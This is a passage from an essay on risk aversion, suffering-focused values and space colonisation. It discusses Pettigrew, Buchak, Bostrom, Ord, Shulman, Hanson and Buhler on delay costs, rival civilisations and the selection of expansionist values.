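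Any bound on the difference humanity makes also conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 0, 10 or 20 units, with equal probability, and some action would change those totals to 21, 0 and 10 respectively. The universe would then have equal chances of being worth 0, 10 or 21 instead of 0, 10 or 20, which is an improvement. But the agent makes a difference of +21, −10 or −10. With the function above, those differences have an average value of −0.29, so the agent rejects the action.

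These problems are serious enough that an agent probably shouldn't settle on a bounded view just because it dislikes betting on tiny probabilities. If it still gives such views some credence, it has to decide how to compare them with unbounded ones. Forethought compares two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The other has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

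If all the views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the safe option wins easily, because dystopia is so terrible on the view that value is bounded above but not below. If the agent instead compares the views in pairs, looking for choices on which each pair agrees, the riskier option wins. Averaging over moral weights raised the same difficulty, that the result depends on how the views are compared.

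### Disliking the gamble itself

An agent can also be averse to risk while thinking that value is unbounded. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so that choice can't be explained by additional species mattering less to her.

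In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that climate policy should put extra weight on the worse possible consequences while giving some weight to the better ones. Her theory of risk-weighted expected utility formalizes this. An agent lists the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. For each step up the list, the agent adds the gain in utility multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

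R is the agent's risk function. It rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1, and if R(p) = p, the calculation gives ordinary expected utility. A function that curves upwards, such as R(p) = p², describes a risk-averse agent. With R(p) = p², the risky reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 species to Sheila, so she goes to the safe one.

Now suppose that expansion is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, and that staying home is worth 0. The expected disvalue is 0.3 and the expected value is 0.7, so δ is 0.43 and the expected utility is 0.4. A risk-neutral agent would go. If R(p) = p², the risk-weighted expected utility is

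−1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02,

and the agent stays home.

If a plan produces only value with probability p and only disvalue otherwise, this agent should expand when the penalty δ is below p/(1 + p), regardless of the size of the two outcomes. The limit is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 0.41 when p is 0.7, and it approaches 0.5 as success becomes nearly certain. Aversion to risk is therefore most restrictive when the case for expansion depends on a small chance of a very good outcome.

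Doubling both the value and the disvalue does not change this limit, although it can matter a great deal to an agent with a ceiling on value. Risk aversion can make a plan unacceptable whatever its size, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer a smaller version of a plan it would accept.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies the theory to whether humanity should try to survive. He considers four futures. In the best, humanity lasts a billion years and nearly everyone is extraordinarily happy. In the worst, it lasts just as long but nearly everyone is in unremitting pain. The two in between are extinction within a century and a broad category of futures that are either mediocre or short.

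In a hypothetical case, a donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful extinction. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 6ε, where ε is tiny. It raises the probability of the long happy future by 3ε and of the middling one by 2ε, but also of the long miserable one by ε, because its efforts might make the future long without making it happy. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 6ε and lowers that of each of the other three outcomes by 2ε.

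Write H, M and X for the utilities of the long happy future, the middling one and extinction, and −T for that of the long miserable one. By expected utility, doing nothing is better than funding the Quiet End Foundation if

3X + T < H + M,

and funding the Happy Future Fund is better than doing nothing if

6X + T < 3H + 2M.

Both hold if the long miserable future is no worse than the long happy one is good, and the middling future is much better than extinction. So an ordinary utilitarian would give to the Happy Future Fund.

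Pettigrew's revised paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) uses the risk function R(p) = p¹·⁵. An agent with this function is moderately risk-averse and would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species as much as seeing about 35 for certain. The table applies this function to Pettigrew's figures, in which one unit is a year of extraordinary happiness for one person.

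| Future | Utility | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Risk-adjusted weight | Risk-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 32 million | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 10¹¹ | 98.5% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 1.5% | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | 1 in 7 million | −1.5 × 10¹² |

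If we count each future as wholly good or wholly bad, the penalty is about 0.01 and the expected utility is overwhelmingly positive, but the risk-weighted total is about −10¹². The Quiet End Foundation ranks best and the Happy Future Fund worst. In this version, each donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

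The table also shows that the verdict changes so much because the risk function cuts the weight of the long happy future by a factor of about 300, while raising the weight of the long miserable one by only half. An agent that thought the long happy future had a 50% chance of happening would give it a weight of about 35%, and a 1 in 10 million chance of misery would hardly matter. The argument therefore relies at least as much on the long happy future being very unlikely as on the agent giving extra weight to the worst outcome.

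Pettigrew varies several of his numbers. The Quiet End Foundation does better than the Happy Future Fund at any probability of near-term extinction, and across a wide range of assumptions about how much the donation achieves. It still does better if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future 2.5 times as valuable. Including artificial minds or settlements beyond Earth increases its advantage, because they raise the stakes in both long futures.

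The result is more fragile if the donations can also improve whatever future we have. With an exponent of 1.5, a small improvement is then enough to rank the Happy Future Fund above the Quiet End Foundation, though a more risk-averse donor would need a much larger one. The result also depends heavily on the probability of the long miserable future, which nobody knows. With the same exponent, lowering that probability from 10 in 100 million to 4 in 100 million reverses the ranking.

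Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to make the future long and good. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw and hopes the paper won't change where anyone gives money. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the argument's premises, such as the utilitarian account of value or the theory of risk.

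### Avoiding misery without ending humanity

*The Monist* published a later version of the paper in 2024, along with a reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even a very risk-averse person shouldn't work towards extinction. They could instead try to prevent the things that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from the long miserable future to the happy or middling futures than to shift the same amount to extinction.

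Voluntary extinction may not be possible either, because everyone would have to stop having children. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore think anyone trying to hasten extinction would have to use means such as war, climate change or dangerous technology. Those could easily fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off, which would make a long, miserable future more likely.

A civilisation deciding whether to colonise space, by contrast, can stay home without killing anyone. But the first part of the reply still applies. Precautions that turn a bad outcome into a good one are better than refusing to expand, if they reduce the risk of the bad outcome by as much. A risk-averse agent should look for such precautions before giving up on expansion.

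Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that risk aversion can count against waiting. They imagine two planets whose civilisations will share the same fate. With probability 0.7 both become utopias, worth 100 each, and with probability 0.3 both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With R(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2 per planet, so a risk-averse humanity would prefer extinction on both. Humanity controls only its own planet, but if it waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology to reach the other one and prevent a civilisation from arising there.

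The risk-averse agent rejects waiting, even though waiting offers a chance to stop the gamble the agent finds unacceptable. The risk-weighted value is −2 if humanity ends itself now and −15.5 if it waits. Waiting adds a middle outcome in which both planets are empty, which reduces the weight of the worst outcome from 0.51 to about 0.28 but reduces the weight of the best one more, from 0.49 to about 0.12.

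This is hard to accept as advice, and it distinguishes risk aversion from concern about suffering. An agent that mainly wanted to prevent suffering would see the new technology as a reason to wait. The earlier result that keeping an option open can only help, apart from any losses from delay, no longer holds for a risk-averse agent.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

Risk aversion could matter even to a risk-neutral agent, because colonisation would affect enormous numbers of other people, and Buchak argues that we shouldn't impose our own attitude to risk on others. If we don't know someone's attitude, she thinks we should choose as if they had the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. She suggests that the limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half.

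Pettigrew supports a weaker principle with the case of eight roped climbers. Their leader has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope without being able to consult the others. The climbers are equally keen to reach the summit and equally afraid of injury, but three are too risk-averse to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice might harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, even a bold decision-maker might have to reject risky expansion.

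Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would want the leader to turn back, but they suggest the simpler explanation that we shouldn't expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

They think the principle becomes unworkable when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties who would grow up risk-averse and be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or she could wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly be satisfied. If she has the first child, then by that child's attitude to risk she should have waited. If she waits, then by the second child's attitude she should have taken the gamble. Whichever she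 chooses, the principle implies that she should have done the other. The founders of a space colony could face the same problem on a huge scale, because their choices would affect both who lives there and those people's attitudes to risk.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a conflict between deferring to people in this way and trying to produce the best outcomes. Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a response to an earlier draft of that paper, illustrates the conflict with two people, Asa and Bea. A safe option gives each of them 2 units. A gamble gives 5 units to one of them and nothing to the other, with each equally likely to win. If both are sufficiently risk-averse, both prefer the safe option. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 units and the safe option always produces 4, so anyone who wants the largest total must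 choose the gamble, whatever risk function they use.

Pettigrew accepts this result. In *Utilitarianism and risk*, he argues that utilitarianism sets our goal but not how much risk to take in pursuing it, so we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the final decision. Those people were each considering their own welfare, while the decision-maker was considering the total.

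Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy Asa and Bea, and he is probably right. If we owe people respect for their attitudes to risk, it seems strange to use those attitudes to choose a formula and then override what both people want. He adds that if only good outcomes matter morally, there is no reason to favour other people's risk functions over any other reasonable ones. The duty to defer would have to come from a moral theory in which something besides outcomes matters, and Pettigrew's argument was aimed at people who don't hold such a theory.

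The natural alternative is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare separately and then add these up. That would respect Asa and Bea, but Mogensen argues that it fails when some people exist in only some of the outcomes. A person has no level of welfare, not even zero, in an outcome where they never exist, so the formula has no value to use for that outcome. Almost everyone who might live in a future interstellar civilisation exists in only some of the outcomes.

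He also considers calculating each person's prospects assuming that a particular population exists, then risk-weighting across the possible populations. In his example, this method lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56 when the only change is an extra person with a life worth living in one of three equally likely outcomes. Considering only the people who are certain to exist is another option, but the principle would then offer little guidance about the long-term future.

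These objections concern attitudes to risk taken from others, so they don't apply to a civilisation that is itself risk-averse. If its risk function is p², it will turn down the gamble with a 70% chance of success and a penalty of 0.43, even if nobody else's attitude counts.

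## What caution costs in time and territory

A civilisation that turns down a gamble today may still be able to take it later, after improving the odds. It loses territory and energy while it waits, but surprisingly little if it has no rivals.

### A thousand years alone

In an article in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) begins with how large the loss looks in absolute terms. If an average star could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling our galactic supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. That seems to make haste overwhelmingly important for anyone who wants to create as many good lives as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up only a minute fraction of what they offer. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.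 (An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically.)

If 10 million years cost about 1% of the value, one year costs about one part in a billion, and 1,000 years about one part in a million. Bostrom was writing about survival, but the same exchange rate works for suffering. Let ℓ be the fraction of the project that the agent loses by pausing, and δ′ its penalty after the pause. If δ is below 1, pausing is better than leaving at once when

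(1 − ℓ)(1 − δ′) > 1 − δ.

If the penalty δ is 0.2, a 1,000-year pause is worthwhile as long as δ′ is below 0.1999992. The agent breaks even if it uses the thousand years to prevent four millionths of the suffering it would otherwise have caused. The pause leaves the agent worse off only if the work prevents less than that, or if δ was already below about one in a million.

Ord (2021) estimates an even smaller loss from delay in *The Edges of Our Universe* by calculating how quickly the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, roughly one part in 5 billion, or about three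 galaxies a year. The table gives Ord's estimates for longer delays and how far each delay would have to reduce a penalty of 0.2 to be worthwhile.

| Length of pause | Reachable galaxies lost | Penalty needed after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | below 0.1998 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | below 0.198 |
| 100 million years | 2% | below 0.184 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 0, just to break even |
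| 10 billion years | 80% | not worthwhile at any penalty |

On Ord's figures, a 1,000-year pause would lose one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies, a fifth of the loss that Bostrom's estimate implies. Ord counts only the galaxies that move out of reach, whereas Bostrom is also concerned with the energy that stars radiate unused. Ord suspects that this wasted starlight matters little, because stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so the starlight would add little for a civilisation that could harvest that energy. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason. His figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and he warns that they may not hold if that model is wrong.

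Some agents would lose much more from a pause. Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, should put more weight on speed, because those people could die before the benefits arrive. Delay also matters more to an agent that discounts the future. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a 1,000-year pause leaves the project with 37% of its value, and an agent with a penalty of 0.2 couldn't make up for that loss even by preventing all the suffering.

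A patient agent also risks extinction while it waits. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a civilisation around only a few stars is vulnerable to disasters such as a nearby supernova. If staying at home adds one in a million to the annual risk of extinction, the added risk over 1,000 years is about 0.1%, a thousand times the loss implied by Bostrom's rate for the same delay. An agent planning a long pause might therefore want to settle a few neighbouring systems first, if it can do so without causing much suffering.

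### Starting late and travelling slowly

Slowing the ships as a precaution reduces the territory a civilisation can reach far more than delaying their launch does. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how many galaxies a civilisation could reach with self-replicating probes, small machines that copy themselves using materials at their destination.

| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million |
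| 80% of light speed | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion |

Nearly doubling the probes' speed multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by about 36. These probes coast after launch, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them down. If they refuelled along the way to maintain their speed, their range would be proportional to speed. Probes that were 1% slower would then have a 1% shorter range, the same loss as from leaving about 165 million years later.

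An agent that expects to develop better engines should therefore be in no hurry. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for a later ship to arrive first. If the early ship travels at speed v₁ and the later one leaves d years afterwards at speed v₂, the later one wins over a distance of L light years when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

with the speeds given as fractions of light speed. Over a billion light years, an improvement of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. If engineers improve the ships while others work out how to prevent suffering, the pause could easily pay for itself before anyone counts the suffering it prevents.

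### A rival some distance away

A lone civilisation that delays loses territory only to the expansion of space, but one with a rival also loses whatever the rival reaches first. Suppose two civilisations are L light years apart and expand at the same speed v. If they set out at the same time, they meet halfway. If one pauses for T years, the other covers vT light years during the pause, and they then split the remaining L − vT equally. The civilisation that paused gets (L − vT)/2 instead of L/2, so the boundary is vT/2 closer to its starting point.

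If two civilizations start a million light years apart and expand toward each other at close to light speed, a 1,000-year pause by one moves the boundary between them 500 light years closer to its starting point. It ends up with 499,500 light years of the line between them instead of 500,000, a loss of 0.1% of its own half, or 0.05% of the whole line.

The boundary extends far beyond that line. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that it is a hyperboloid, which curves around the civilisation that started later. Olson's formula for the volume on each side implies that, when the civilisations can travel much further than the distance between them, the pauser's total territory also shrinks by a fraction of about vT/L, which is again 0.1% in this example.

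The table shows what an agent with a penalty of 0.2 loses by pausing for 1,000 years when expansion is close to light speed. The last column shows how much the pause would have to reduce the penalty to be worthwhile, leaving aside what the rival does with the territory it gains.

| Distance to rival (light years) | Share of own half lost | Penalty needed after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | below 0.1992 |
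| 100,000 | 1% | below 0.192 |
| 10,000 | 10% | below 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 50% | not worthwhile at any penalty |
| 1,000 | 100% | not worthwhile at any penalty |

An agent should give up at most a fraction δ of its project, where δ is the disvalue penalty, to get rid of all the suffering. It therefore shouldn't pause for longer than δL/v years, where L is the distance to a rival in light years and v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At close to light speed, a penalty of 0.2 allows a pause of about 200,000 years if the rival is a million light years away, but only about 10 years if it is 50 light years away.

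These figures are for two civilisations that would otherwise have left at the same time. An agent that waits until it sees a rival is much worse off, because the light from the rival's launch travels only slightly faster than the rival's ships. If the rival is a million light years away and expands at 99% of light speed, it will have covered 990,000 light years by the time that light arrives. Only 10,000 light years are left to divide, and a further 1,000-year pause would reduce the agent's remaining share by about a tenth. Olson finds that faster ships help a civilisation in this position only up to a point, beyond which it loses more from the rival's greater head start than it gains from its own speed.

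### Rivals who start from the same place

When two groups start on the same planet, L is close to zero, and so is the time either can wait without losing territory. If their ships are equally fast, the group that leaves a year later arrives everywhere a year later. Sandberg assumes that whoever claims a place first keeps it, because the owner could destroy the resources rather than let an invader have them. A short pause could then lose the cautious group almost all the territory. Luck might make up for a delay of a few years on an intergalactic journey, but it would help less on a trip to the nearest stars.

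After a 1,000-year pause, the cautious group could try to catch up by building faster ships. If they were faster by 0.1% of light speed, they would overtake the leaders about a million light years out, with most of the reachable universe still ahead. But by then the leaders would control the Milky Way, and Sandberg shows that the group with more resources wins such a race, because it can send probes of the same mass to all the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster.

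The pressure to leave immediately is weaker while technology is improving quickly, because anyone who launches too soon risks being overtaken. Sandberg thinks rational competitors might therefore all wait until their engines are about as good as they can get. A humane group could use that time to study suffering without falling behind. But the waiting isn't entirely stable, because the group with fewer resources expects to lose a fair race and so has a reason to launch early and in secret.

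### Eudaimonians and Locusts

A civilisation might avoid this problem by taking territory first and deciding later how to use it. Carl Shulman set out the case for this strategy in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations that live near each other and start colonising at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy people.

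The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry one instruction that the Locusts' probes don't, about what to do at the end. Any probe already needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might add a billionth to the data. It could even be a simple order to obey later messages. The data would be a small part of a probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

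Armstrong and Sandberg also expect data to be light. Stored at the density of DNA, all the data a probe needs would weigh no more than a few grams. But their model probe has a payload of 30 grams, so data could be a larger share of the mass than Shulman supposes. Even if a probe were all data and its speed fell in proportion to its mass, a billionth more data would put the Eudaimonians only 10 light years behind after 10 billion light years.

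The Locusts would run out of reachable universe long before they could surround a neighbour that is only slightly slower. In endless space, even a tiny difference in speed would be disastrous for the slower civilisation, because the faster one would eventually enclose it. If they start L light years apart and the slower one's speed is lower by a small fraction ε, it can travel about L/ε light years, on the side facing away from its rival, before it is enclosed. For a separation of 10 light years and an ε of one trillionth, that distance is 10 trillion light years, but nobody can travel more than about 16.5 billion.

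The margin is thinner if the difference is a billionth, since the Locusts could then close the ring at about 10 billion light years. But this assumes the journeys are otherwise identical. Shulman points out that meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would cause much larger differences than the instruction does, so luck would decide who reached most of the distant galaxies first. Luck couldn't make up for a large handicap, such as slower ships. If two civilisations are a million light years apart, either would lose little by pausing for 1,000 years, but if one has ships that are 1% slower, its rival will enclose it within about 100 million light years and take nearly everything beyond.

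The Locusts might also spend enormous resources on small gains in speed, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that competition at the frontier would select for behaviour that kept colonists there. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would match this spending wherever they gained more than they used up. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, so they could stop matching it well before the last places were settled, and they would have no reason to use up those places for speed.

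In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that a civilisation could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used each place only once that place was too far behind the frontier to affect the competition, but he said this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

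The reply is reasonable, since a machine can be built to wait indefinitely, but somebody still has to decide to build it that way and forgo using the resources in the meantime. How much they forgo depends on how much the race consumes. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that a colony uses up resources in producing the next generation of probes and can't quickly turn them to anything else. Armstrong and Sandberg's much more encouraging estimate is that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy, which would leave almost all resources for later.

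### Taking territory without using it

Buhler calls this idea the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" in an earlier post of his sequence, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023). He acknowledges that it is a good reason to doubt that values much affect how fast a civilisation spreads. A commenter there adds a reason from physics. If very efficient engines are possible, even a civilisation with little desire to expand will travel at close to light speed, and one with a huge desire to expand can't go much faster.

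Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation happy for the universe to stay empty might still send out unobtrusive "police probes" to stop anyone else from taking it. This may appeal to an agent with a heavy disvalue penalty. Probes that guard a galaxy without developing it create little value, but they may also create little suffering, and they give the agent time to decide what to do with it.

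Some of that thinking can take place while the ships are in flight. A ship travelling at 99% of light speed needs about 1,010,000 years to cover a million light years, while a radio message needs a million. People at home can therefore send instructions up to about 10,000 years after launch and still have them arrive before the ship. For a star 10 light years away, the window is only about five weeks.

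Correcting mistakes would be harder than sending instructions. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many times a new colony could exchange signals with its home galaxy before the expansion of space cut them off. If a civilisation spreads at close to light speed, new colonies in seven-eighths of its final territory will be too far away to send even one message home. By Olson's formula, a new colony could report a problem and get an answer in only 1/(1 + 2v)³ of the territory, where v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. That share is about 4% at close to light speed. Slowing to half of light speed raises it only to about 12%, and the territory would be much smaller.

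The home civilisation could still broadcast general orders to many of the other colonies, but it would never find out whether the orders had worked. In most of the territory, "decide later" therefore means that the colonists or their machines decide. Olson's limit doesn't apply within a group of galaxies held together by gravity, such as the one containing the Milky Way, so a civilisation that stayed inside its own group could keep correcting itself.

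### What cannot wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by creating happiness later, because they are only delaying something good. An agent that minds suffering must also avoid causing it while expanding. Buhler argues that some of this work can't wait until the territory is secure, and compares postponing it to building powerful AI first and making it safe afterwards. The problems he lists are conflict, suffering during the expansion, and the danger that the agent's values will drift or be hacked.

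Buhler says that humane agents have to think about conflict before they meet anyone, which takes time and resources away from colonising. How much time depends on how far away the others are. A rival a million light years away won't meet the agent's ships for about 500,000 years, so the agent can launch now and send the ships a bargaining strategy later. Groups on the same planet have already met, so they would have to negotiate before launch. In that situation, even a short delay could be ruinous.

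Both sides have to do much of this work, however, so that part isn't a handicap. Positive utilitarians would lose happy worlds in a war, so they also have reason to plan for one. The humane group's handicap is that it alone must protect itself against threats that work only on someone who minds suffering, such as a threat to torture simulated people. If most of this extra work is designing commitments not to give in, it should delay the launch without slowing the ships.

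**Suffering during the expansion.** The programs that steer probes and run factories might suffer, and nobody can prevent that suffering after the galaxies are full. One of Shulman's commenters suggested that every probe running out of energy might feel as if it were starving to death. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, and that even very unpleasant control programs would be unlikely to outweigh the happy lives that came later. He may be right about the balance, which would support a low δ, but the agent would still want to know whether it could avoid the suffering without giving up much.

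Finding out which programs suffer would delay the launch. Replacing them with slower ones could be more serious, depending on how the civilisation spreads. If it moves in short hops of 10 light years at close to light speed, and the slower programs add a year to shipbuilding at each stop, the frontier advances about 9% more slowly. A faster competitor would soon surround it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the probes fly directly to their target galaxies, and two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. An extra century in each generation would therefore add only a few hundred years in total, however far the probes fly.

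Some advanced technology might also be impossible to develop without running programs that suffer. A commenter under *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compares advanced technology to a summit. If many paths lead up, an agent that refuses one can take another, but if every path involves creating minds that suffer, a civilisation that refuses to create them will never reach the top. Nobody knows whether any important technology requires creating such minds.

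Buhler argues that humane agents have more to lose than positive utilitarians if drift or hacking changes their values, because the result could be a near miss. The invented table of outcomes included a 1% chance of a near miss, which would replace the planned happiness with eight times as much suffering. A positive utilitarian would count this risk as a loss of 1% of the planned happiness. An agent that weighed suffering and happiness equally would count it as equivalent to a loss of 9%, so it could justify a delay about nine times as long to remove the risk.

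Shulman thinks computers can prevent accidental drift with very few resources by comparing several copies of their instructions and correcting any errors. Armstrong and Sandberg add that having few generations of probes leaves few opportunities for values to change. Both points concern faithful copying, which gives no protection if the original instructions were wrong. Designers would have to check those thoroughly before launch.

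Hacking is a particular problem for pre-emptive colonisation. The lightest instruction in Shulman's model, an order to obey later messages, would also be the most useful to an attacker, because anyone who could forge a message could take over the colony. Writing the final goals into the probe would prevent this, but the agent would then have to settle on its goals before launch. The agent must therefore accept some delay or some risk of hacking, although strong authentication might make the risk small.

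### Costs and attitudes

The other items on Buhler's list describe what humane agents tend to be like, and don't show that preventing suffering takes time. He says that pre-emptive colonisation works only if humane agents are patient enough. This is true, but positive utilitarians have to be patient too, since they would also rather have their happy worlds sooner. Unless humane agents are unusually impatient, the need for patience gives neither group an advantage.

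He also observes that people who worry about suffering today tend to be sceptical about colonising space, and he suspects the same would be true of our successors and of aliens. Such doubts could keep a group at home. But if two groups had the same concern for suffering and the same ships, and only one had the doubts, the difference between their territories would come from their views about colonisation. The correlation might help someone predict which groups will expand, but a humane group that has already decided to expand can't use it to estimate how much its precautions will slow it down.

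Buhler's last item is the special concern that humane agents may have about suffering that they themselves cause. This concern raises their penalty and may make them willing to accept a longer delay, but it doesn't make any precaution take longer. Such an agent might let a rival take a galaxy that it could have reached first, because it would rather not be responsible for what happened there.

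## Whether competition favours agents with no penalty

Buhler's sequence is about which values will control the future, so it matters to him who gets the territory that cautious agents give up. If groups with different values compete for space, he expects those with little concern for suffering to end up with most of it. He argues first that competition favours expansionist values in general, and then that it disfavours concern for suffering in particular.

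### From a small cost to a rare value

The general argument is the Grabby Values Selection Thesis:

1. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to acquire territory and resources, but some values favour expansion more than others.
2. Other things equal, agents whose values favour expansion more will acquire more.
3. Therefore, other things equal, such values will be over-represented among the agents that control the most resources.

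In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler compares agents that value spreading for its own sake with agents that would hate to cause "space pollution". He calls the thesis trivially true, which is fair because it would hold even if the first group got 50.1% of the universe and the second 49.9%.

The Upside-focused Colonist Curse applies the same reasoning to suffering:

1. An agent that disvalues suffering expects its expansion to cause some, so its disvalue penalty is above zero.
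2. The penalty gives it a reason to spend time and resources on precautions, or to leave some territory alone.
3. In a race, those precautions cost it territory.
4. Agents that don't mind suffering have a penalty of zero and no comparable handicap.
5. Therefore, other things equal, agents that mind suffering will get less territory than agents that don't.
6. Therefore concern for suffering will become rare among the agents that control most resources.

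The move from 5 to 6 is weak because caution can put agents at a disadvantage without making cautious values rare. A 1,000-year pause, for example, hardly matters when the nearest rival is a million light years away. A small disadvantage could make cautious values rare if it recurred and the losses compounded over many rounds of expansion, or if a small lead decided who got everything.

Buhler accepts that the argument counts against every value except expansion itself, since a group that wants to fill the stars with happy people also wants something besides territory. But he thinks the effect on such a group is much weaker, because it can take the territory first and create the happiness later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. A group that wants to prevent suffering can't fully postpone its aim in this way, because some of the suffering would occur during the expansion.

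### Hanson at the frontier

The idea goes back to Hanson's 1998 paper on burning the cosmic commons. Astronomers had been guessing how advanced alien civilisations would behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, thought aggressive ones would destroy themselves, leaving the galaxy to peaceful ones. Hanson wanted to replace such guesses with economic analysis.

In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and send out more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, and that the process has gone on for a long time. Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, T the time between them, and G the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. The colonists at the very front are the ones who

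maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Suppose a colony at the front could deliver two surviving seeds. Some of its descendants could launch earlier with fewer resources, deliver only one, and pull ahead to become the new front. This continues until each colony at the front delivers one survivor on average, however many seeds it launches.

Hanson doesn't discuss suffering, but we can add it to the model. Suppose one line of colonists at the front spends 1% of its resources on checking whether its machines suffer, and so delivers 0.99 survivors per colony instead of 1. After 100 generations it has 37% as many colonies at the front as it started with, and after 1,000 it has about one for every 23,000 it started with. It could keep up its numbers by moving more slowly, but then it would fall behind the front.

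That result applies only to the front, and most of the colonised universe would eventually be far behind it. Hanson expects stragglers who share their ancestors' preferences to rush after the others. But he says perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is the possibility of slower waves of colonists with different preferences. The first wave would ignore resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of the mass and light of the stars it passed. A second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half the volume. Humane colonists could therefore be absent from the front and still control a great deal, as long as nobody stopped them from using what the first wave had left.

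### Within a civilisation and between civilisations

Hanson's colonists compete with others from their own civilisation. Buhler distinguishes this from selection between civilisations, in which those with more expansionist values get more territory than their neighbours. He thinks selection within a civilisation is much stronger unless values stop changing early, because there is far more room for it, a reason he credits to Hanson. A civilisation may contain billions of agents that copy, persuade and replace one another for millions of years. Selection between civilisations involves far fewer competitors and generations, and each civilisation might expand only until it met its neighbours.

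The exception is early value lock-in, which would fix the values of those in charge before more expansionist values had time to spread. Selection within the civilisation would then end, leaving only selection between civilisations.

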